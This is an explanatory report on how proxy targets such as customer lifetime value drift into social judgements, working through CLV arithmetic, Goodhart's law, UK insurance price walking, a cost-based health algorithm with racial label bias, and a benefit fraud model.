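# Metric drift in deployed scoring systems: how customer lifetime value and other proxy targets come to stand in for social judgements

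## What is a proxy target, and when has a metric drifted?

Companies and public bodies use scoring systems to forecast something countable about a person, such as the profit a customer will bring or the cost of a patient's care. The system calculates a score from the organisation's records on that person, like purchases, insurance claims or hospital visits, and staff or software then act on it. Metric drift is a growing gap between what the score measures and what its users take it to mean. For example, a firm may build a forecast of profit and some years later treat it as a ranking of who deserves good service, though nobody decided that the two were the same.

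Customer lifetime value (CLV) is the present value of the profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship, with a pound due next year counted as worth a little less than a pound today. It sets a ceiling on what a firm should spend to win a customer, but it also has other uses. *Consumer Rating Algorithms Score Big with Businesses, Governments*, in Communications of the ACM, describes organisations that score customers to decide what price they pay, how long they wait on hold and whether they may return what they bought.

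### From purchase records to treatment

Suppose a broadband provider has a customer called Anna. Its files record her start date, tariff, payments, helpline calls and yearly renewals, but not what she thinks of the service. The head of customer service wants to know which customers are loyal, so as to look after them. Loyalty is the construct, meaning the thing a score should stand for. Often nobody can observe a construct directly. Gupta and Zeithaml (2006), in *Customer Metrics and Their Impact on Financial Performance*, similarly class what customers do as observable and what they think as unobservable.

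Because the firm cannot record loyalty, it uses profit from continued custom as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the construct. To build a model, it needs a more specific measure, called the target variable or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. The firm cannot wait thirty years for a customer relationship to end, so it uses whether past customers renewed within twelve months. A target variable that stands in for a construct in this way is a proxy target. In Anna's case, the firm has already substituted profit for loyalty and renewal within a year for a lifetime of renewals.

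The model compares Anna's records with those of earlier customers and puts her chance of renewing at 0.9. A formula converts that chance into her score, £330. A score is the system's output for one person. The procedure is an extrapolation. *Three Empirical Methods for Calculating Customer Lifetime Value* (Zhang, Whitler and Venkatesan, 2024) describes CLV analysis as summarising the profit from an average past customer and projecting it forward.

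The last step is the decision. The firm sends callers with scores above £200 to a short phone queue. Anna gets through in two minutes. Ben, who has the same tariff and a score of £132, waits twenty minutes.

Any step in this chain can fail while the others hold. The renewal forecasts may be very accurate even if renewal is a poor sign of loyalty. When the firm compares its forecasts with what customers later did, it checks only the step from score to target variable. Auditors have separate tests for construct validity, which is whether the score measures the construct.

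### The arithmetic of staying

Let *m* be the yearly margin, meaning what the customer pays less what it costs to serve her. Let *r* be the probability that she renews each year, and *d* the yearly discount rate. She pays the first margin today. In a year's time she is still a customer with probability *r*, and the firm divides that payment by 1 + *d* because it comes later. The year after, both factors apply twice, and so on without end:

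CLV = m + m·r/(1+d) + m·r²/(1+d)² + … = m(1+d) / (1+d−r)

Customer lifetime value can be calculated by multiplying the margin by one plus the discount rate, then dividing the result by one plus the discount rate minus the retention probability. This gives the value before subtracting the acquisition cost, which is the money the firm spent to win the customer. The formula assumes that margin and retention stay constant and that a customer who leaves never returns.

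With *m* = £60 and *d* = 10%, Anna (*r* = 0.9) is worth 66/0.2 = £330 and Ben (*r* = 0.6) is worth 66/0.5 = £132. They buy the same thing at the same price and cost the same to serve, so the whole difference of £198 comes from *r*.

*r* does not show why a customer stays or leaves, and a higher *r* raises the score whatever the reason. Anna may stay because she likes the service, because no other provider reaches her street, because she has never compared prices, or because she dreads losing an old email address. Ben may leave because he is fickle or because his job makes him move every summer.

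The formula has an early precedent in the pricing of life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley priced them using records of births and deaths in Breslau. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes his method in modern terms as adding up the expected discounted payouts over the rest of a person's life. CLV has the same form, except that the payments end when the customer leaves the firm. The English crown was then selling annuities at one price for all ages, which was too low for the young and too high for the old. A fair annuity costs a young buyer more because she will probably collect for longer, and it would be odd to treat that price as a judgement of her character.

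Even as an estimate of profit, the number depends on how it is calculated. Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* gives a version in which the first margin arrives at the end of the first period, and only if the customer stays: m·r/(1+d−r). Anna is then worth £270 and Ben £72, one margin less each, which raises Anna's value from 2.5 to 3.75 times Ben's. Teachers of the subject also disagree on the basics. In *The Confusion About CLV in Case-Based Teaching Materials*, Bendle and Bagga (2016) reviewed 33 cases, checking whether the calculation started from revenue or from contribution (roughly, the margin above), whether it used discounting, and whether it subtracted acquisition costs. They found considerable confusion.

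More fundamentally, no firm ever observes one person's *r*. In *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, Fader and Hardie (2010) work through a hypothetical group of 10,000 subscribers. One third renew each year with probability 0.9 and two thirds with probability 0.5, and no individual's probability ever changes. The group's retention rate still climbs from 63% at the first renewal to 80% at the fourth, because most of the people likely to leave have already left. A manager who saw only that curve could easily mistake the rise for growing loyalty among individual customers.

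In the same example, one person's score is an average over the groups she might belong to. At a margin of $100 a year, and counting only future payments, a subscriber from the steady group is worth $495 and one from the other group $92. Someone who has renewed four times has an 84% probability of belonging to the steady group, so her expected value is $430. She is actually worth either $495 or $92, and the firm cannot tell which.

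How much this matters depends on the use. In a similar exercise, *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)* (Fader and Hardie, 2017) estimates that a new customer is worth $362 on average, although about 37% leave after a single year and bring in $100. The standard deviation for one customer, calculated from the paper's variance, is about $325, or 90% of the average. For a thousand customers together, it is about $10,300, or under 3% of their $362,280 total. That is accurate enough for an investor valuing the whole customer base, but a helpline that sorts callers one at a time is subject to the 90% spread on each caller.

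### Why a profit forecast is not a social judgement

A social judgement is a decision about what a person needs, deserves or can be trusted with. Suppose Anna and Ben both lose their connection on the same morning. Their need is the same, but their scores are £198 apart. If Ben works from home and Anna is on holiday, he needs the connection more but still has the lower score.

The two are also tested in different ways. The firm can check a profit forecast by waiting to see what the customer pays, but payment records can't show whether Ben deserved his twenty minutes on hold. Judging that requires a standard of fair treatment and reasons one could give Ben.

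One score can also support opposite treatments. Because Anna's *r* is high, the firm may put her in the short queue to keep her, or it may raise her price at every renewal because she will probably stay anyway. (Raising a customer's price at each renewal for reasons other than risk or cost is called price walking.) Either policy might be the more profitable one. Since the firm could use the same £330 to justify both, the figure is hard to read as a measure of what Anna deserves.

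A firm can fairly claim that it makes no social judgement when it uses customer lifetime value to decide where spending on shorter queues or advertising will earn its money back. If recruiting a customer costs £200, customers like Anna bring in £130 after that cost and customers like Ben lose £68, so the firm can decide whom to advertise to without judging what either deserves. But if the returns desk refuses Ben a refund because his low score looks like a sign of dishonesty, it is deciding whether to trust him. The claim is also weaker once managers call high scorers "our loyal customers" and forget that their loyalty is a guess. Psychologists and accounting researchers call this habit surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the construct it stands for.

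### Four situations that the word "drift" can blur

When people complain that a metric has drifted, they may be describing any of at least four situations, which need different remedies. This division is the report's own, not a standard taxonomy.

The target may have been a poor proxy from the start. If half of the firm's renewing customers stay only because no rival serves their street, renewal was already a poor sign of loyalty at launch. The mismatch between the target variable and the construct may also be systematically worse for some groups than for others, which is called label bias. Strictly speaking, this is not drift, because the gap was there all along. The organisation noticed it late, perhaps because the model kept predicting renewals accurately.

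The link between proxy and construct may also have weakened. Suppose renewal reflected satisfaction when customers could cancel online, but the firm then made them phone during office hours to cancel. Dissatisfied customers now stay too, so renewals hold up but are a weaker sign of satisfaction. If the firm made the change to increase renewals, this is a Goodhart effect, in which optimising a proxy weakens its link to the construct. The link can also weaken without anyone optimising the proxy, for example when the only rival in town closes. The model's accuracy may dip during the change, but it can recover completely after the firm retrains the model on newer records, even though the link is still weak.

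A change of use occurs when an organisation applies an unchanged score and target to a question they were not designed for. For example, the advertising team commissions CLV to cap its spending, then the helpline uses it to order the queue and the returns desk uses it to look for abuse. Enthusiasts have encouraged this. In Wharton@Work's *CLV* (2015), the marketing professor Peter Fader called CLV a "gold standard metric" that marketers, research and development staff, human resources and senior executives could all share. Sharing a number can stop departments quarrelling over whose figures to use, but each department has its own question, and CLV was designed for only one of them. Here too, the score can still predict its target perfectly.

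Finally, only the data may have changed. The firm expands into university towns, where customers move every year, and the average score falls. This is data drift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs. The model may need refitting, but a score of £132 still means what it did before. The use of the score can also change while the inputs stay the same, as when the returns desk starts using it to handle refunds. A monitoring system that compares this month's inputs with last year's will therefore detect the move into university towns but miss the score's new use.

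Under the definition given earlier, a metric has drifted when its link to what it stands for has weakened or when people use it differently, because both widen the gap between what it measures and what people take it to mean. A metric that was a poor proxy from the start has such a gap but has not drifted, at least until people rely on it for more than they did at launch. Data drift alone means neither that a metric has drifted nor that it is a poor proxy.

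### Goodhart and Campbell

The worry about such gaps is usually traced to two remarks from the 1970s, one about money and one about social statistics. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Research at the Bank of England had given some grounds for confidence. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche) cites an earlier finding that equations for money demand explained the past accurately enough to guide policy, then re-examines it in the light of newer experience. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of a 1975 paper, calls that experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". In a later recollection, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Charles Goodhart says that the oil shock and high inflation might have explained some decline in the old relationships, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities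 the authorities had chosen as targets. He had claimed, more or less as a joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a wider claim about social indicators such as school test scores. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark doesn't mention this damage to the process being measured. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that once the scores become the goal, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

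The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording. It is blunter than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. All three versions describe a measure that worked until people put pressure on it. They do not cover a target that never matched its construct, or a score that one department has borrowed from another. In both cases the number can mislead without any pressure.

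## How did customer lifetime value come to decide how people are treated?

Peter Fader told Communications of the ACM in the late 2010s that marketers and retailers had scored customers in some form for nearly half a century. The basic version of customer lifetime value (CLV) uses only purchase records of how recently a customer bought, how often she buys and how much she spends. She will hardly notice if a firm uses the result to choose which email to send her or how much to spend on finding similar customers. The score matters more to her when the firm looks at it while she is waiting on the phone, asking for a refund or renewing a contract.

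### What firms reportedly do with the score

Fader described some of these uses on American public radio on Black Friday 2018, in Marketplace's *How companies are sizing you up based on your behavior as a customer*. A company may give its best customers a special number to dial, or have better-trained staff answer their complaints, which he said was "actually quite common". If a valuable customer looks likely to leave, the company may give her attention that a less valuable one would not get. The programme's introduction also mentioned airline seat upgrades.

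Neither the interview nor the magazine article names a firm that treated anyone in a particular way because of a score. Much of the detail comes from Fader, who knows the trade well but has also sold customer scoring as a co-founder of Zodiac, which Nike bought in 2018. Customers can't easily supply examples either, because twenty minutes on hold feels the same whether a score or a staff shortage caused it.

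Official evidence from the United States is broader but nearly as anonymous. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, ordered eight companies that supply pricing and customer-sorting tools to hand over documents. The FTC (2025) published its staff's early findings from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients between them. Some of the tools can sort shoppers by the total revenue a retailer expects from them over time, or by their "loyalty". According to their documents, some suppliers measured loyalty by how often a person shops and how much she has spent, which is much the same substitution as Anna's broadband provider made.

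A retailer can use such groups to change which promotions, products or search results a person sees. In one illustration, a pharmacy gives its regular customers a worse deal than its occasional ones. It leaves the regulars out of a special offer because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who may stop buying there.

But the pharmacy is hypothetical, like most of the FTC's examples. The agency may publish material from such a study only in a form that protects trade secrets, and its staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. Suppliers also claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5% and margins by 1–4%, but those figures come from company documents and marketing material, and the staff left the effect on prices for later work. The study is good evidence that a retailer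 can buy software that groups people by expected lifetime revenue, but it does not establish that any retailer charged someone more because of her group.

### The case for treating customers differently

Fader argued to Marketplace that firms favour some customers anyway, and that a score quantifies this and makes it "a little bit more accountable". His conditions were that everyone should get a baseline standard of service, that firms should reward good customers rather than penalise bad ones, and that they should not drop people for being unprofitable. He also wanted customers to know their scores, as Americans now know their credit scores. Sunil Gupta of Harvard Business School told Communications of the ACM that online shopping has made it easy to hunt for bargains, so firms offer better service to their valuable customers to stop them leaving for a lower price.

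This argument is reasonable, especially where the extra service takes nothing away from other customers. A firm has a limited amount to spend on keeping customers, and spending it equally would mean spending some of it on many who are about to leave whatever the firm does. It is harder to separate rewards from penalties in a queue. Anna waits two minutes and Ben waits twenty. If half of all callers are like Anna and the rest are like Ben, the average wait is eleven minutes, which is roughly what everyone would face in a single queue with the same staff. Anna therefore saves about nine minutes because Ben waits about nine minutes longer. Fader's baseline standard would protect Ben only if the firm set a maximum acceptable wait and hired enough people to keep to it.

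Fader said that some customers "really deserve the VIP treatment", and that people who queue for hours on Black Friday probably don't deserve the extra effort shops make for them, because they spend little during the rest of the year. The word "deserve" makes a forecast of spending into a judgement of the person, though he may have meant only that the effort isn't profitable.

Tom Meyvis, a marketing professor at New York University, raised the practical objection in Communications of the ACM that firms that score people can end up with one group that is angry about mistreatment and another that feels entitled and is easily disappointed. In British home and motor insurance, customers whom the insurer expected to keep for years often paid more, although both sides of this argument assume that a high score brings better treatment.

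### How insurers built lifetime value into the price

The insurance case is far better documented because a regulator had access to the firms' internal workings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial companies in the United Kingdom. Its first detailed account, *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), covered 18 firms that sold home insurance and drew on more than 100 meetings and interviews with their staff. A larger study of home and motor insurance followed, with an interim report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), and a final report a year later. The three reports describe the pricing methods in some detail but don't name the firm behind any particular practice.

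An insurance price has three parts: the claims the insurer expects to pay, the cost of running and selling the policy, and a margin. Two neighbours with identical houses and the same risk of a burst pipe should have much the same expected claims and costs. Their prices can still differ, because nearly all the firms in the FCA's sample varied the margin from person to person. Only one applied the same margin to all its business.

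Insurers choose the margin by forecasting how customers will behave. A conversion model estimates how many people will accept a first quote at each possible price, and a retention model does the same for renewals. Other models estimate who will buy extras, such as legal cover, or pay by instalments with interest. A lifetime value model then uses these forecasts to calculate CLV, counting income from the extras as well as from the policy. The retention probability *r* is no longer fixed for each customer, because the insurer estimates how it would change if the price went up.

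Firms' pricing models used anywhere from under 50 to over 400 factors. Some also bear on risk, such as whether a house has a smoke detector. Others, such as the customer's browser, the time of day she bought the policy and where she shops, are less obviously connected to burglary or fire. A few firms also used automatic renewal, under which a policy continues unless the customer stops it, as a sign of how much she was willing to pay. At least one charged customers who had it higher margins. The FCA found that in most cases customers had to telephone to cancel automatic renewal, even if they had bought the policy online.

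The same study describes how, at firms that let customers negotiate renewals, the computer system could generate a discount for call-centre staff to offer, and its size depended partly on the customer's lifetime value. Several firms told the FCA that unhappy customers could ring up and negotiate, but none of the renewal documents it reviewed mentioned this, so customers had to know to ask.

### Why the price rises for one customer and not the other

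The broadband example shows how a retention forecast becomes a price. Suppose the provider considers charging £30 a year more. Its costs stay the same, so the yearly margin would rise from £60 to £90. Anna rarely compares prices, and her probability of renewing would fall only from 0.9 to 0.88. Ben compares them every year, and his would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. With the same 10% discount rate as before:

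Anna: 90 × 1.1 / (1.1 − 0.88) = £450, up from £330

Ben: 90 × 1.1 / (1.1 − 0.2) = £110, down from £132

An optimiser is software that tries different prices and picks the one with the best forecast result. Here it would raise Anna's price and leave Ben's unchanged, so she would pay £30 a year more than him.

A high *r* is not enough to cause this. The formula divides by 1 + *d* − *r*, so a 50% higher margin raises a customer's value only if this divisor grows by less than 50%. Anna's divisor is 0.2 and can rise to 0.3, so the increase is worthwhile as long as her renewal probability stays above 0.8. If she liked the company but was careful with money, and the increase cut her probability to 0.75, her value would fall to £283 and the optimiser would not raise her price. If Ben's probability fell only to 0.4, his value would rise to £141 and he would pay more too. The software selects people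 who will not react to a higher price, and a long record of renewing helps to identify them.

The same arithmetic explains why a firm might sell to new customers at a loss. Suppose it expects to earn the £90 margin from the second year onwards. Anna has an 88% chance of still being a customer in a year, when her remaining custom will be worth £450, so her future renewals are worth £360 today. Ben's are worth £20. If the firm cannot tell them apart and loses £40 on each in the first year, it gains £320 overall on Anna and loses £20 on Ben. The firm breaks even if one new customer in seventeen is like Anna and the rest are like Ben.

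Insurers did something similar on a large scale. In home insurance, the FCA found that firms often priced new policies as much as 30% below cost, then raised prices sharply in the second and third years, aiming to break even after two or three years. Many firms in the later study kept raising the margin after they had recovered the discount, a practice known as price walking. The FCA's final report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), calls the strategy "lifetime value pricing".

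The regulator's economists measured its effect by calculating what a customer of typical risk for each kind of policy would pay, depending on how long she had been with her insurer. The ten-year figures below, from the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report Annex 3* (2020), compare someone who renews every year with someone who pays the new customer's price every year, assuming that the risk stays the same.

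| Policy | New customer | With the insurer for more than 5 years | Extra paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | £782 |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | £817 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | £1,043 |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 | £666 |

These averages do not track individual customers. The FCA gave three reasons why margins rise with length of custom. Insurers raised individual customers' margins from year to year, mostly over the first five renewals. Customers on high margins were slightly more likely to renew. Firms could also identify likely renewers and charge them more. The last two reasons would increase the share of high payers among long-standing customers even if nobody's margin changed, much as Fader and Hardie's steady subscribers came to dominate their group.

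### Who paid the high prices

For its 2019 findings, the FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 price-setting businesses, covering more than two million home policies and nearly four million motor policies. It also surveyed thousands of policyholders and linked some of their answers to the records to compare what people paid with their income and their understanding of insurance. For each policy, it compared the premium with the claims the insurer expected, so a high premium on a flood-prone house did not by itself count as overcharging.

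It defined a high price as one at least 50% above the market average for the customer's risk. By that measure, about 4 million home and 2 million motor policyholders paid high prices in 2018. If they had paid the average for their risk, they would have saved £1.2bn in total, or roughly £200 each.

That sum does not measure what customers as a whole would gain if insurers changed their pricing. To cut those premiums and keep the same income, insurers would have had to charge other people more. Some of the 6 million had also received a discount in an earlier year, and not all of them were long-standing customers. Among those paying high prices, about a quarter of home policyholders and nearly half of motor policyholders had been with their insurer for less than four years.

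The FCA reported that one in three people who paid high prices showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as poor health, a recent bereavement or little money to fall back on. That may be no higher than the rate among customers in general. A different survey in the FCA's 2020 annex found such a characteristic in 35% of all motor customers and 36% of those with combined buildings and contents cover. The FCA's statistical models gave some evidence that vulnerable people paid slightly more for home insurance, though the results varied from model to model. They gave no evidence that vulnerable people paid more for motor insurance.

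The evidence on income is clearer but covers only people with combined buildings and contents insurance, because the FCA had too few responses from people who insured just one or the other. Among those with combined cover, people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. The FCA also found that customers who seemed not to know how the market worked, or how good their deal was, paid margins 6 percentage points higher than other customers in home insurance, but only 1 point higher in motor insurance.

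A model used to find customers who will accept a price increase can easily pick out people who struggle to shop around, even if no field in the data is marked "vulnerable". A few firms had noticed this, reviewed their pricing factors, and changed or dropped some that had unintentionally correlated with vulnerability. The FCA did not name the factors, so it is hard to judge how much difference this made. All 18 firms in the earlier home insurance review had a policy for vulnerable customers, but the FCA found they used it mainly in their call centres and not when setting prices.

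### What happened after the ban

Since 1 January 2022, home and motor insurers in the UK may not quote a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, by FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), reports that existing home customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more afterwards. Supervisors looked into firms that still showed a gap and generally concluded either that technical pricing errors had caused the breaches or that the firm could explain why its margins rose the longer customers stayed.

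In motor insurance, by contrast, new customers already paid more than existing ones, and the gap widened after the ban. Chan and colleagues count this as a success, because long-standing customers are on average a much lower risk and so should pay less. Before the ban, new customers paid only £20.76 more, because price walking had used up most of the discount that existing customers' lower risk would have earned them. Afterwards, new customers paid £109.19 more. Their prices had risen by £111.14, while existing customers' prices rose by £22.71 in a period of high inflation.

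A change in the gap does not show whether customers as a whole paid less, so Chan and colleagues estimated what prices would have been without the new rules. They put the average saving in motor insurance at £6.63 per policy. Over ten years that would come to about £1.6bn, with a plausible range of £163m to £3.0bn. Before the ban, the regulator had predicted a saving of £2.5bn for motor insurance, which is within that range but well above the central estimate.

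It had also predicted savings of about £1.7bn in home insurance, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on prices there. Other market changes may have outweighed the rules' effect, or it may have been too small for the method to detect. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that home customers were worse off. The evidence that the ban changed who pays what is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made insurance cheaper overall.

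### Did the switchers' savings justify the practice?

The obvious defence of the old system is that it benefited people who changed insurer every year, since they could get a discounted first-year price each time. The winners were not necessarily well off. In the FCA's 2018 review, the groups that seemed likely to gain included unemployed renters, private renters with children and people with low credit scores. The likely losers included the over-65s and those who paid monthly. If that was the general pattern, price walking moved money towards some households that needed it.

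It is unclear whether this was the general pattern. The 2018 comparison used prices that firms supplied for example customers, and the firms that provided figures for low credit scores covered only about 12% of the market. A year later, with better data, the FCA found no evidence that the pricing practices made insurance more accessible to people on low incomes, who were paying higher margins on combined home cover.

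Economists have a subtler defence, that competition can give the stayers their money back in advance. If rival firms could recognise Anna, they would compete for the £360 her future renewals are worth by offering her larger and larger first-year discounts. Ben would get almost no discount, because his renewals are worth only £20. Anna would pay more each year after the first, but she might pay no more than Ben over her whole time as a customer.

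The regulator tested this on people who bought a new policy in 2014, comparing what they paid in the first year with how many times they had renewed by 2018. In motor insurance, the median margin was 16% of the premium for customers who never renewed and 11% for those who renewed four times, so the customers who stayed did get a slightly better deal at first. For combined home cover, there was no apparent relationship between first-year price and renewals, and for contents cover, customers who renewed four times had paid slightly more in the first year. The FCA concluded that there was very little evidence of lower first-year prices to make up for the later increases. Firms generally could not identify well enough at the outset who would stay, or did not discount enough to compensate them.

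Switching also takes time and effort, which people in the FCA's survey valued at about £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor, or 21% and 13% of the average premium. According to the FCA's final report, firms spent about £2.4bn a year on attracting business, and there was no evidence that their profits were excessive. Some of what the stayers overpaid therefore went on advertising and commission rather than to switchers or shareholders.

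On balance, the defence is partly right. Frequent switchers probably did gain, and the regulator warned before the ban that they might lose from it. But much of their gain depended on other people not realising what was happening. Public opinion is of limited help, because people judged the same price gap differently depending on how it was described. In the FCA's survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a comparable new customer, while about 80% thought it fair that people who shop around save money.

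### Was this metric drift?

The insurers' analysts who set the prices probably did not mistake customer lifetime value for a measure of loyalty or merit. They built lifetime value models to estimate how much profit a customer would bring at different prices. The forecasts were uncertain for individual new customers, as the first-year prices suggest, but they were accurate enough for firms to charge likely renewers more and keep most of them. A more accurate model would have made the unfairness worse, because firms could have identified those customers more reliably.

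The FCA found that insurers used lifetime value to decide both how much to spend on winning customers and what to charge them. For the first, they estimate what a customer is worth at a given price, and for the second, how much more the customer would tolerate paying. Finding both uses together doesn't show that one grew out of the other, though one could argue that it did. But a model that includes customers' reactions to price was presumably built with pricing in mind.

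The misunderstanding was more on the customers' side. According to the FCA's annex, 39% of people who had been with their home insurer for more than five years believed that price rises were linked to rising costs, compared with 26% of new customers. They thought the renewal price reflected the cost of insuring them, when part of it reflected a forecast that they would not leave. Because they never saw the score, this falls outside the definition of metric drift, though it is a similar mistake about what a number means.

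It is less clear how much senior managers knew, because some may have taken high renewal rates as proof that customers were content. The FCA complained in 2018 that in many firms the board or executive committee was too distant from pricing decisions, or oversaw them too little, to know whether customers were being treated fairly.

The remedy was consistent with this diagnosis, since it restricted prices rather than models. According to the FCA's annex, an insurer may still estimate a customer's price sensitivity and take it into account, provided that it sets the price for an equivalent new customer on the same basis.

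## What happens when the target is a poor proxy from the start?

British insurers knew that lifetime value was a forecast of profit, but many American hospitals used a forecast of spending to judge how much help a patient needed. Spending understated need more for Black patients than for White ones, so the score had label bias from the day the hospitals began using it.

The evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from the outside, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records.

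### A forecast of cost used as a measure of need

The hospitals were choosing patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm's manufacturer used the total cost of a patient's care over the coming year as the label for need. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this general kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

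Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance; 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

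The score predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the algorithm only against cost, its target, would have found almost no racial difference.

The researchers then compared how ill patients were at equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Diagnosis counts may miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

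Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The records don't show why. The researchers suggest that poorer patients find it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

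### What a different target would change

To estimate how many patients this affected, the team simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to forecast, which no working algorithm could know in advance. It measures the size of the disparity, not the result of a repaired algorithm, so a hospital that changed its target should expect a smaller improvement.

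The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, left out race and changed only the label. They tested the models on the third of the data they had kept out of training. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of patients selected | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
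|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of the illness among its patients.

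Even a hospital that cared only about saving money would have reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but they point out that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and even increase some, such as primary care. The programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. Changing the target to avoidable cost by itself raises the Black share to 21.0%.

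Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. It would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This first experiment used existing records, so it did not measure what hospitals gained from the new label afterwards.

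Tools that predict cost still seem to be in use. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe them as widely deployed, although they cite the 2019 study rather than a new survey. They see the choice of cost as natural because hospitals keep much of their data to support insurance billing. They also question the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, a problem that a better measure of need would not solve.

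Developers who find unequal results often retrain the model with a penalty for unfairness but keep the same target. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, argues that if the model is predicting the wrong quantity, they should reconsider the target, and even whether the task suits prediction at all.

### Why better forecasts leave the gap in place

Suppose a patient's recorded cost equals her need multiplied by her access, the share of the care she needs that she gets. Access is 1 in one group and 0.7 in the other. The hospital enrols everyone with a forecast cost of at least 80. Members of the first group qualify with a need of 80, while members of the second must have a need of 80/0.7, or about 114. A woman in the second group with a need of 100 has a cost of only 70 and misses out, while a man in the first group with a need of 85 gets a place.

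Improving the forecast makes these thresholds sharper but doesn't move them, so the threshold for the woman's group stays at a need of 114. Suppose the first version of the model forecasts costs 15 too high or 15 too low, equally often. The woman's forecast is then 85 or 55, so she has an even chance of qualifying. A perfect model would always forecast 70, and she would never qualify. Someone else in her group with a need of 120, and therefore a cost of 84, would go from an even chance of qualifying to always qualifying.

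More data has the same limitation. With enough examples, a typical model forecasts the average outcome among people whose records look alike. If the target is the construct plus some error, then:

score = average construct, given the records + average error, given the records

Extra data makes the estimate of both terms more precise but does not reduce the error term. In the example, the error is zero for the first group and minus 30% of need for the second. Leaving group membership out of the records does not remove this error, because past bills that are 30% too low for a patient's illness still lead to a low forecast.

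The hospital's gap was smaller than the one in this example. If the number of chronic conditions is a fair measure of need, a 26% difference at the cut-off corresponds to an access value of about 0.79.

### Benefit claims: mistakes counted as fraud

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, an advance on their first payment. A model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses the advance.

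Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a claim form. According to Coston, DWP's target was instead whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which groups a person who invents a tenancy with one who misremembers a date. The department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the description of the training data. The National Audit Office's account, as reported in UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, refers to historical claimant data and fraud referrals. The exact mix of outcomes is not public, but if it includes staff decisions, the target also contains any mistakes those staff made.

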